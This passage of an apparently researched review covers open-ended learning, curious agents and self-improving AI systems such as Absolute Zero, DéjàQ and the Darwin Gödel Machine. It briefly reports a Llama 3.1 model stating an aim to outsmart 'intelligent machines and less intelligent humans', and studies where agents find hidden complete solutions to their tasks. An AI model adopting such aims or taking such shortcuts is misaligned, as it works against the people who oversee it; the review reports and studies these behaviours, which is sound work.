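| Coding | 22,000 human-written, coding | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The coding model improved by 15.2 points in math although it had trained only on questions about programs. Its average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best earlier result for a model of this size and type, but that earlier model had started from the general version of Qwen2.5. When both methods started from the general version, training on human-written math tasks produced an average 1.8 points higher than training on self-written tasks. The self-written tasks brought the general model to about the same level as its developers' own instruction-trained version, which averaged 46.7.

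Larger models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two kept improving. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gained only 3.2 points. It also occasionally produced worrying text, including a stated aim of outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight.

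Learning to write better tasks accounted for little of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general model only to solve tasks, and just prompted it to propose them, its average score was 45.4 instead of 46.8. Five more correct answers on a 30-question math competition in the benchmark set would make up that difference. Removing the examples of earlier tasks lowered the average by 3 points, which suggests that variety mattered more than the reward for difficulty.

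### Evolving problems from human templates

In DéjàQ, Röpke and colleagues reward only the solver and use an evolutionary archive to keep the problems varied. The archive starts with templates for grade-school math problems and sorts the problems by setting, such as professional or recreational. The model in training rewrites a problem with high learnability to fit a setting where the current problem has low learnability. The new version replaces that setting's current problem if its learnability is higher.

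In one problem, a fog bank takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles of a city 72 miles across, so it covers the whole city in 2,048 minutes. The model can rewrite the problem by moving the fog to a scientific experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence about rooftops, or changing the mathematics. In one example with changed mathematics, the fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slows "uniformly" to half that speed by the far side. The model's answer of 384 minutes is correct if the speed falls steadily over time, but the answer is about 399 minutes if it falls steadily with distance.

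Röpke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways. The first three tests below contain grade-school problems. Each problem has one extra clause in the second test and two in the third. MATH-500 is harder and more varied.

| Training | Basic | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 77.4% | 62.6% | 68.0% |
| Random problems from the templates | 85.4% | 63.4% | 51.6% | 62.6% |
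| Template problems chosen by learnability | 87.6% | 64.2% | 46.4% | 63.2% |
| New settings only | 94.1% | 84.1% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| All three kinds of rewriting | 94.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% | 69.6% |

Training on the narrow set of original templates made the model worse, even when the program picked the most learnable problems, so the improvement came from the rewriting. The improvement on MATH-500 is too small to be clear, because each score has a margin of error of about 4 points.

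### Wrong answers and narrow practice

No interpreter checks the answers in DéjàQ, so Röpke and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to look for invalid problems. Before training, 22.2% of the model's problems were invalid when it changed only the setting, and 43.7% were invalid when it used all three kinds of rewriting. After the model was trained as a solver, the first rate rose to 35.7% and the second fell to 36.6%.

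The designers expected learnability to filter out bad problems, because a solver's answer rarely matches an incorrect answer key. This worked with the untrained model, but with the trained model, the problems with the highest learnability were more likely to be invalid.

Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 problems are ambiguous, and the solver gives the expected answer to them half the time. It also solves 60 of the other 80 half the time, so a quarter of the most learnable problems are ambiguous. After training, it has mastered 50 of those 60. Their learnability has dropped to zero, and two-thirds of the most learnable problems are now ambiguous. The stagnation that Yang, Fu and colleagues warn about could be one result.

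Errors did not build up when the model rewrote the same problem ten times in a row. Röpke and colleagues suggest that a stronger solver leaves fewer problems that are both new and correct. They also suggest training the model to write problems. In *Absolute Zero*, this training helped only slightly, but the interpreter had already removed the wrong answers.

Narrow practice can also reduce the variety of a model's solutions. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) trained some copies of a model on AppWorld, a set of everyday chores in simulated apps, and others on a broader range of command-line tasks. On the ordinary AppWorld test, the narrowly trained copies solved 43.8% of tasks in a single attempt, and the broadly trained copies solved 34.7%. With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained copies were slightly ahead, at 64.3% to 62.0%, though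 individual runs overlapped. People supplied these tasks, but a proposer that settles on one type of problem could have a similar effect on its solver.

### Agents without a task

In all these systems, a reward or score guides the choice of problems. Two studies instead let already trained models act without either and observed what they did.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) used Qwen3-4B, a small model that could run code and read and write files. They encouraged it to be curious and instructed it to set itself a task at the start of every run. It could keep information between runs only by writing it to a file.

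Without input from a user, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, and programs that check for leap years, palindromes, prime numbers, and perfect or square numbers. These are standard beginners' exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's training data. The agent often got stuck rereading the same files. It sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, and then set itself the same one again. Telling it to save each task with its actions and outcome gave the most varied results. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent complied in the next run but didn't save the request, so the effect soon wore off. Nachkov and colleagues studied the agent only qualitatively and don't report how often any of this happened.

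Cloos and colleagues used much stronger models on the simulated island with cubes, a rock and a ring. The 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 did more varied things than the small model had. One turned a game of catch into juggling by adding heights, timing rules and more objects. Another canceled its own record of 50 juggling cycles after working out that the cube had never been in the air. The agent that mostly laid patterns made one in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It checked a list of its earlier patterns to avoid repeating a shape, but it kept doing the same kind of thing for a day.

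Whenever an agent ended its turn, it got an automatic message asking it not to stop and to do whatever it wanted. In longer sessions the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so Cloos and colleagues restarted them every hour, keeping only their files. Some agents still took breaks, during which they answered each message with a single dot. Because the agents were restarted regularly, the study doesn't show that they can stay active indefinitely on their own.

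The researchers compared these agents with 13 newcomers on four goals, allowing an hour for each. The table gives the results for three of these goals.

| Result | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the highest point | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 | more than half |

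The agents' weights had not changed, so the advantage had to come from their notes. The island starts with only enough cubes for two five-block towers, so an agent has to make more cubes with the rock to build a third. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. Experienced agents were not generally better than newcomers at building a single tall tower, and two of them stacked only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer. One agent had written that it could stack blocks reliably only by throwing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers removed that note. The pattern-laying agent had recorded as "verified" that jumping lifts it about two centimeters, and had advised itself to give up climbing.

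The experiment shows that time on the island was useful, but not that free choice made it so, because no agent spent the 30 hours on assigned exercises. The range of activities depended heavily on the model. It was much narrower for agents running GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6, and only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. Five Claude agents that ran without the description of themselves as curious and easily bored showed no clear difference in range.

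### Five conditions for curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents sample without curiosity. To support this view, they set five conditions for calling an agent curious and propose tests for four of them.

| Condition | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and score it |
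| Update from interaction | Improve its predictions during an episode through what it observes | Check that errors on unseen cases fall more than for an agent without those observations |
| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for the improvement it expects | Offer actions of similar value for the task and see whether it prefers the informative one, and stops doing so when its intrinsic signal is removed |
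| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the observations have left its context window | Clear the context and see whether accuracy survives with its stored files but not without them |
| Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself what is worth predicting | None |

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject someone else has chosen. The fifth condition applies only to open-ended settings.

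Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves programs that worked and reuses them as skills. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that it isn't curious, because it has no component that scores its predictions about the game and so cannot choose actions for what it would learn from them. The AI Scientist generates research hypotheses, and AlphaEvolve alters programs to raise a score. Both can choose their own subgoals, but people define the problem, so they fail the fifth condition. The paper does not assess these two systems against the other four conditions, and a system that fails only the fifth could still be curious in the narrower sense. The paper's example of an agent that meets the first four is WorldLLM, which writes hypotheses about a text game.

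These verdicts follow from the published designs. When the relevant computation may happen inside a neural network, the authors recommend saying only that curiosity has not been demonstrated. This is weaker than their general claim that current agents do not explore curiously, but for many of these agents the evidence supports only the weaker claim.

### Agents that ignore what they find

Amayuelas and colleagues cite as support a study by Engländer and colleagues, who hid complete solutions in the environments of agents working on set tasks. In two benchmarks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command described as returning the full solution. The table shows how often an agent's commands brought the solution into view ("found") and how often the agent then opened, ran or called it ("used").

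| Model | Terminal-Bench, found | used | SWE-bench, found | used | AppWorld, found | used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 37% | 98% | 17% | 98% | 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% | 50% | 53% | 6% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, with extra training | 80% | 50% | 94% | 15% | 91% | 6% |

Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 in runs where they found a solution but didn't use it. It identified no case in which the agent suspected a trap. Usually the agent never mentioned the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. Developers also train models not to cheat, which could make a model ignore a solution without giving a reason. But the rate on Terminal-Bench stayed at about 37% when the solution was in an ordinary-looking README file, which is evidence against this explanation.

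On Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from low to high increased its use of the solution from 11% of runs to 37%. Asking the model, at the moment of discovery, whether anything it had seen might be relevant raised this to 53%. Changing the sampling randomness had almost no effect, which fits the claim that varied output is different from curiosity. Three attempts to train the behavior into a model also failed.

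Among the prompts that Engländer and colleagues compared, those that made agents most curious also gave the best results on the original benchmarks. They write that this is true of settings in general, but adding a file editor improved performance on SWE-bench while making agents less likely to use a solution they had found.

These experiments reveal less about curiosity than Amayuelas and colleagues suggest. Their paper cites the experiments as evidence that agents do not measurably improve their predictions from what they observe, but Engländer and colleagues measured actions, not predictions. Using the solution would also have served the agent's external goal, so ignoring it was as much a failure to pursue that goal as a lack of curiosity. All three models date from 2025, and the rates may differ for newer ones.

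### Can reading count as learning?

Amayuelas and colleagues discuss the objection that in-context learning is already compression progress. They accept that it could satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that in-context learning alone doesn't make an agent choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement disappears when the observations leave the context window.

Schmidhuber's way of counting bits helps settle part of this dispute. In the example of the lamp that lights at every second step, no bits are saved if "the model" means only the weights, because the weights haven't changed. If the model also includes the transcript of a thousand steps, the transcript takes up as much space as it saves, like the memorized coin tosses. But if the agent writes the rule in a short note, the note can replace most of the transcript, and the agent has made compression progress without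 changing its weights.

The agents on the island wrote such notes. Their skills survived an hourly reset but disappeared when the researchers deleted the relevant entries. This closely resembles the proposed test for retaining an improvement, although it measured performance instead of predictions. Fixed weights therefore do not rule out curiosity, and Amayuelas and colleagues allow that a system with stored memory could qualify. They add that memory works only through a limited context window, so lasting, large-scale learning may still require changing the weights.

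Their strongest objection is that agents must act for the purpose of learning. Elmoznino and colleagues met this condition partly by training a separate policy to seek learning progress. One agent on the island also came close to meeting it. The agent guessed that blocks flew higher when it threw them during a jump because they inherited its speed, and predicted that throwing while falling would shorten the flight. It tried this and was right. But this is a single episode picked from many hours of activity. The proposed test, switching off the intrinsic signal, is also hard to apply because the agent has no separate signal of that kind. The nearest equivalent is removing the description of the agent as curious, which made no clear difference.

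Amayuelas and colleagues also consider training that does change the weights, but object that it happens across episodes, too late to affect the agent's next action within one. This is true of a finished model, but less so of *Absolute Zero* during training, when every update affects both the next problems and the next solutions. The model in Zhao and colleagues' system predicts what programs will do, improves using the interpreter's output and keeps the improvement in its weights. It falls short mainly because its proposer is rewarded for difficulty, which can stay high when nothing is being learned. People also chose Python and the three types of question, so the model can choose what to investigate only within those limits.

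## What open-endedness means and the case for pursuing it

To researchers, an open-ended process must do more than run forever without repeating itself. A language model that keeps writing new Python problems could do that, but so could a counter that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on. Researchers disagree about what else to require, and three simple cases show how their definitions differ: a source of random numbers, the counter, and a system that plays a fixed game perfectly.

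### Conditions from artificial life

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes, such as evolution, in computer simulations. In 2014, Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four conditions that an evolving population must meet to be open-ended. According to the summary in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, they are:

1. An individual has to meet a minimal criterion before it can reproduce.
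2. As individuals evolve, they create new ways to meet that criterion.
3. Individuals make their own decisions about how to interact with the world.
4. The way the program represents individuals does not limit how complex they can become.

None of the three test cases contains a population, so they all fail for the same reason. Turning them into populations is more informative. Suppose each individual carries a number, and its offspring carries the next number up. The numbers grow without limit, but a larger number doesn't create a new way to reproduce, so the second condition fails. It also fails if the offspring's numbers are random, or if every member of the population plays a fixed game perfectly.

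Researchers can check these conditions by reading a program's design before they run it. In the original POET, for example, obstacle courses reproduce, but a short list of numbers describes each course, so POET fails the fourth condition. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a program that meets all four may still stop producing anything new.

### Novel and learnable to an observer

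The 2024 definition, by Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, drops the requirement of a population. An observer watches a system's products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

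- Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later product T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

In other words, something harder to predict always lies ahead, but seeing more of the past always makes it easier to predict.

A fair coin isn't novel in this sense, because the hundredth toss from now is no harder to predict than the next one. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that occasionally switches to an arbitrary new distribution of noise. Each channel may be a surprise, but the television isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help to predict later ones.

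Whether the counter is open-ended depends on the observer. An observer who has learned to add one predicts every later number without error, so nothing is novel. But if an observer's model can only repeat the last number it saw, it predicts t after seeing t numbers, and its error on number T is T − t. This error grows with T and shrinks with t, so the counter is open-ended for this observer.

Hughes and colleagues accept that whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. In their example, a series of aircraft designs is open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, which finds nothing new in them. They consider humans the most important observers. The observer's choice of error measure also determines which features of a product are interesting, so the definition leaves open what counts as interesting,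 which OMNI uses a language model to judge.

A system can be open-ended while it is learning a fixed game, but once it has finished, it produces the same policy every time and is no longer novel. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Its moves surprised experts, who could improve by studying them, but later versions could still beat people who had learned from earlier ones. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a three-dimensional world, stayed novel for about a month. Its progress then began to level off because of the limits of the task space and the size of its network.

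A researcher can save a system's products, fit a model to the early ones and measure how well it predicts the later ones. The result applies only to one observer over one period. No finite run can prove that less predictable products will always follow, or that none will.

### Information that improves performance

A system might keep producing novel and learnable policies without getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make this objection and base their own definition on how much an agent has to know to earn a given reward. They consider only bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and gets a reward, and its choices don't change the environment. If θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, the "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is

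B_ρ = the smallest possible I(θ; A),

taken over all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ. I(θ; A) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the choice of action reveals about θ.

Suppose a prize lies behind one of eight doors. An agent that chooses at random finds it one time in eight and needs no information about where it is. To find it half the time, an agent needs at least 0.6 bits of information, and to find it every time, it needs 3. This minimum is the bit-equivalent of the agent's expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its expected reward, averaged over the first T steps, grow in proportion to T.

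A fixed game can't meet this condition. If each complete strategy counts as one action, an agent never needs more information than it takes to pick out one strategy, which is about 20 bits for a million strategies. Predicting fair coin tosses needs 0 bits, because no knowledge of the coin improves the guesses. The counter is like an agent that earns n points for naming the number n. Its reward can grow without limit, but its bit-equivalent stays at zero because it needs no information about its environment to name a larger number.

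Zhu and Van Roy prove that one environment qualifies. It resembles an endless row of switches, each of which adds a fixed, unknown amount to the reward when on. The amounts follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent can turn on any finite number of switches, but it sees only the noisy total. An agent that knows nothing should leave them all off. Once it knows a switch's value, it can turn the switch on if the value is positive. This adds an average of 0.083 to the reward per switch learned, and there are always more switches to learn about.

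The agent has to widen its search gradually. If it considers only the first M switches, its bit-equivalent never exceeds M bits. If it uses Thompson sampling, a standard method, and considers more and more switches at once without time to learn about them, its expected reward falls toward minus infinity. Zhu and Van Roy also prove that a version with rewards of only 0 or 1 is open-ended, so rewards don't have to grow without limit.

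This definition excludes all three test cases without depending on an observer, but it is the hardest to apply. Calculating the bit-equivalent requires the probability of every possible environment and the reward for every action, which researchers know only for problems they constructed themselves. The definition also doesn't cover environments in which actions have lasting effects, such as POET's obstacle courses. Researchers who build such systems still rely on counts like ANNECS.

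### Clune's argument for AI-generating algorithms

Clune's 2019 paper argues that an algorithm that learns as much as possible for itself may produce general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter, sooner than people can assemble it from hand-designed parts. The argument rests on five premises:

1. The manual route is long. Researchers first have to discover every necessary building block, and Clune lists dozens of candidates. Then someone has to combine them into one machine, which may take a project on the scale of the Apollo program.
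2. Learned solutions eventually replace hand-designed ones. In computer vision, researchers first wrote the rules by hand, then designed features by hand and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012, programs learned the whole system and did better.
3. This trend will extend to machine learning itself, including network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments.
4. Evolution has already shown that such a process can work.
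5. Computing power will keep growing, and a simple search can use as much of it as there is.

Clune concluded that this route was more likely to reach general AI first, but stressed that he was very uncertain. He expected the manual route to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term.

The fourth premise shows that the route is possible, but not that it is fast. The second premise is weaker for environments than for image recognition, where researchers could count correct answers. Nobody knows how to score an environment by how much general intelligence it will eventually produce. Clune raises this problem using an example from Stanley and Lehman. Selecting bacteria by IQ test results would get nowhere, because they would all fail equally. A score can also lead a search into a dead end. He therefore doubts that optimizing environments directly for a very ambitious goal will work.

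Large language models fit neither route neatly. People designed their basic architecture and training methods and wrote most of the text the models first learned from. Clune counts training data as part of the third pillar, generating environments, so existing human text supplied much of what he expected an algorithm to generate. If these models reach general AI first, his prediction will have been wrong in that respect. The manual route was also less difficult than the first premise implied. Developers got very far by training one fairly uniform kind of network on far more data, without first combining dozens of separately designed parts. That success supports the premises about learned solutions and computing power.

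Hughes and colleagues argue that more human data will not be enough for superhuman AI. To do better than any person at a wide range of tasks, a system must find solutions that nobody has written down, so it must produce its own explanations and test them against evidence. They propose combining open-ended search with language models, as Clune had already done in OMNI. Clune has described human discovery as "standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets", and his later systems start from models trained on such data.

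Researchers have also made progress on the first two pillars, learned architectures and learned learning algorithms. AI Central's *Self-Improvement* reports that ASI-ARCH, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 high-performing designs for attention, the mechanism language models use to relate different parts of a text. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a system that evolves learned optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights.

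But automated research can stall. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, language models proposed ideas for improving AI training, and a system tested them in real experiments. The search often stopped finding better ideas early on. Training a model on the results raised the average quality of its ideas but not the quality of the best ones, because the model converged on simple ideas.

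In July 2026, Clune told the magazine Der Spiegel that there was about a 10% chance of AI that can improve itself within two years and a 50% chance within five. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that Clune believes solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining. The computer scientist Zitong Yang, who was about to join OpenAI, told the magazine that people still decide which part of a program the AI should improve, and that AI isn't yet good enough at judging its own results.

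### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find for realistic systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, with Clune as a senior author, replaced the proof with a test. Their program starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with Python code around it that lets it run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

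1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores and fewer working offspring have a better chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

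The underlying language model never changed, and the self-modifications used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over 80 rounds, agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent did almost equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not generally easier. Part of the best agent's higher score on them probably came from choosing an agent that happened to suit those tasks.

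Most of the improvements were not specific to one model or benchmark, as this table shows.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Zhang and colleagues also removed the two main parts of the design, one at a time. When the first agent made all the modifications, scores rose but soon leveled off. When the program kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made later progress harder. Both versions did worse than the full one on both benchmarks. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent helps explain the value of the archive. Twice in that line, a new agent scored lower than its parent but later led to better ones.

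People chose the coding tasks and the tests that decided whether an agent had solved them. The program could not change the tasks, the tests or the rules for choosing parents, so its open-ended search among agents always served the same purpose. If an agent solved every task, scores could not rise any further, just as a perfect player of a fixed game cannot improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, as POET's obstacle courses do.

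### Changing the improver and the test

Later systems loosened some of these restrictions. One is the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), from KAUST, the Saudi university where Schmidhuber works. It estimates an agent's potential for further improvement from the performance of all its descendants, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains. The machine's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing this potential exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine.

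*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another project with Clune, addresses a different limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on agents improving their own code, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. Getting better at writing poems would not help it do that. The original program also used a fixed procedure, designed for coding, to generate instructions on what to improve. In the new version, one part of the program solves tasks and another can modify the whole program, including itself.

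The researchers tested this on two tasks outside coding: predicting whether conferences accepted research papers, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median test scores of five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
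| Original, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the differences. The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement came from learning the format. Hyperagents did not do significantly better than the version people had adapted by hand, but they matched it without that work. On Polyglot they reached 26.7%, below the original program's 30.7%.

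The improvers also became more generally useful. Some added a lasting memory and tracked performance. The researchers tested improvers that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots by having them build agents to grade answers to Olympiad math problems. These improvers produced substantially better graders within 50 attempts, while the original improver's median gain was zero. *Hyperagents* still kept the tasks, tests and language model fixed, and its researchers state that they have not shown unlimited or accelerating improvement.

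The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from a team led by the University of Cambridge, changes the test as well. The program keeps its evaluator fixed for a period so that scores remain comparable. A new evaluator can then replace it if it does better on examples with trusted answers, in which case the program discards the old scores. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports that a panel of AI judges accepted papers from the resulting writing agents 1.78 to 1.86 times as often, and that graders became 9% more accurate. The second result is stronger evidence, because it compares grades with known answers. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) also reports better results in coding than a version with a fixed test. The rising standard prevents an agent from exhausting one test, but it still depends on trusted examples from outside.

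### Recursive

Clune also co-founded Recursive, a company that plans to build self-improving AI with open-ended algorithms. It launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million in funding. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports results from a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and uses the outcomes to choose the next ones.

| Task | Previous best | Recursive |
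|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model in five minutes (prediction loss in bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Train a small language model to a set level as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up 235 programs for graphics processors (1.0 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

A public project involving dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents set the first of the previous records. Recursive's system also beat that record when starting from a much simpler model, although Recursive notes that the language models the system used may already have learned many of the techniques.

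These are real improvements to how people train AI, but people chose the three goals, partly because those goals are easy to measure. Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, regards using one AI to train a smaller one as automated research, a very weak form of self-improvement. According to Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva*, he expects a fully self-improving AI to have access to every stage of its own development, from training data to final training, but he expects people to set the rewards and goals it follows when building its successors.

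## What has been proved about ideal curious agents

Results like Recursive's show only how far a system got in a limited time. Researchers have proved theorems about where a system ends up in the long run, but mostly for idealized agents. In this work, "convergence" can mean that the world model approaches the truth, that the reward approaches zero, or that the agent's behavior settles into a fixed routine.

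Suppose a room has four switches. Each one always lights either a red lamp or a green one, and the agent considers both colors equally likely, so it lacks four bits of information. If its reward is the information it gains, the first try of each switch brings one bit. Once it has tried all four, its world model is correct, so nothing in the room can bring more reward. All actions are then equally good, and the agent's behavior depends on its rule for breaking ties. It might press the first switch forever or pick switches at random.

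A similar limit applies to any ideal learner whose initial uncertainty is a finite number of bits, H₀. By its own estimate, it can expect to gain at most H₀ bits in total. It can therefore expect to take at most H₀/0.1 steps with an expected gain of at least 0.1 bits each, or 40 steps for the room with four bits.

The three kinds of convergence don't always occur together. The robot that gets reward for prediction error has settled into watching a coin, but its reward stays at 0.25 per step. An agent whose world model is too simple to improve gets no reward for learning progress, even though the model is still wrong.

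### Planning for information

In *Planning to Be Surprised*, Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) ask how an agent should act to learn about its environment as quickly as possible. Their agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis about the environment and updates these probabilities after each observation. The information gain from an observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones.

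For example, suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal odds. The table shows what the agent learns from one toss.

| Result | Probability | Chance afterward that the coin is two-headed | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.08 bits |
| Tails | 1/4 | 0 | 1 bit |

The expected gain from the first toss is ¾ × 0.08 + ¼ × 1 ≈ 0.31 bits. A second toss adds an expected 0.24 bits, and the expected gain from both is 0.55 bits. Sun and colleagues prove that expected gains always add up in this way. The proof uses the fact that an agent's average future belief equals its present one, which in this example means ¾ × ⅔ + ¼ × 0 = ½.

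The actual gains from individual observations don't have to sum to the overall gain. Suppose another coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal odds. After one head and one tail, the agent's beliefs are back where they started, so it has gained nothing overall. But the separate gains were 0.53 and 0.74 bits, so an agent that added them would credit itself with 1.27 bits. Compression progress on a fixed history avoids this, because setbacks count as negative reward.

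Because expected gains add up, an agent can plan for information as other agents plan for reward. With τ steps left, the value of action a after history h is

q_τ(h, a) = g(a | h) + E[max q_{τ−1}(h′, a′)],

where g is the expected gain from the action itself, h′ is the history after the next observation, and the maximum is over the next action a′. An agent may therefore walk down a corridor where it learns nothing if the corridor leads to a room full of untested switches. The proof that this plan is optimal works backward. With one step left, the best action is the one with the largest expected gain. If the agent knows the best plan for the last nine steps, it can find the best plan for ten by comparing the possible first steps.

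Exact planning needs far more computation than any real system has. With 4 possible actions and 10 possible observations, looking ten steps ahead means considering about 10¹⁶ sequences.

Sun and colleagues also analyze a cheaper method for worlds with a finite number of states, S, in which the current state and action determine the odds of the next state. At each step, the agent treats the current expected gains as if they were fixed rewards and finds the best policy for them. If it has n observations of an action in a given state, including those its initial beliefs count as, the expected gain from another try is less than

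(S − 1) / 2n,

measured in units of about 1.44 bits. With ten states and 100 observations, that is less than 0.045.

If every state is reachable from every other, this agent will try every action in every state infinitely often. If it stopped trying one of them, the expected gain from that action would stay the same while the gains from all the others fell toward zero, so the agent would eventually try it again. Its estimates therefore approach the true probabilities, and the expected gain per step approaches zero. Its behavior doesn't have to settle, because even a tiny difference in expected gain can change where it goes next.

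The total gain may also grow without limit if H₀ is infinite, since the earlier limit doesn't apply. For example, if a coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1, the expected information from T tosses grows with the logarithm of T, because there is always another decimal place to learn.

Real environments break two of the theorem's assumptions. A camera image rarely shows the full state of the world, and a robot that falls off a cliff can't return to every earlier state.

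### AIXI and the Gödel machine

Sun and colleagues let the designer choose the initial probabilities. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, sets them by a general rule. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives shorter programs exponentially more weight. A 10-bit program gets about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. After each observation, AIXI reduces the weight of the programs that predicted it badly, then picks the action with the highest expected future reward under the new weights. No computer can do this exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce its next output.

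In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber defines optimal curiosity using a version of AIXI that maximizes compression progress instead of external reward. The compressor must be practical so that the reward is computable, but the controller can be as powerful as AIXI. He presents the combination as a reference point for what is achievable, not as something to build.

The theorem shows that no other agent gets more expected reward than AIXI when all computable environments are weighted as AIXI weights them. It doesn't show that AIXI learns the truth about its environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a simplified example with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of ½. The second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give 1.

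Trying the second button at the start is worthwhile for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9. On a scale where ½ forever is worth 0.5, one early test raises the expected value to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tests the button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Another test is then worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries the button again, even if it starts paying at step 101. Its behavior has become fixed while its beliefs are wrong.

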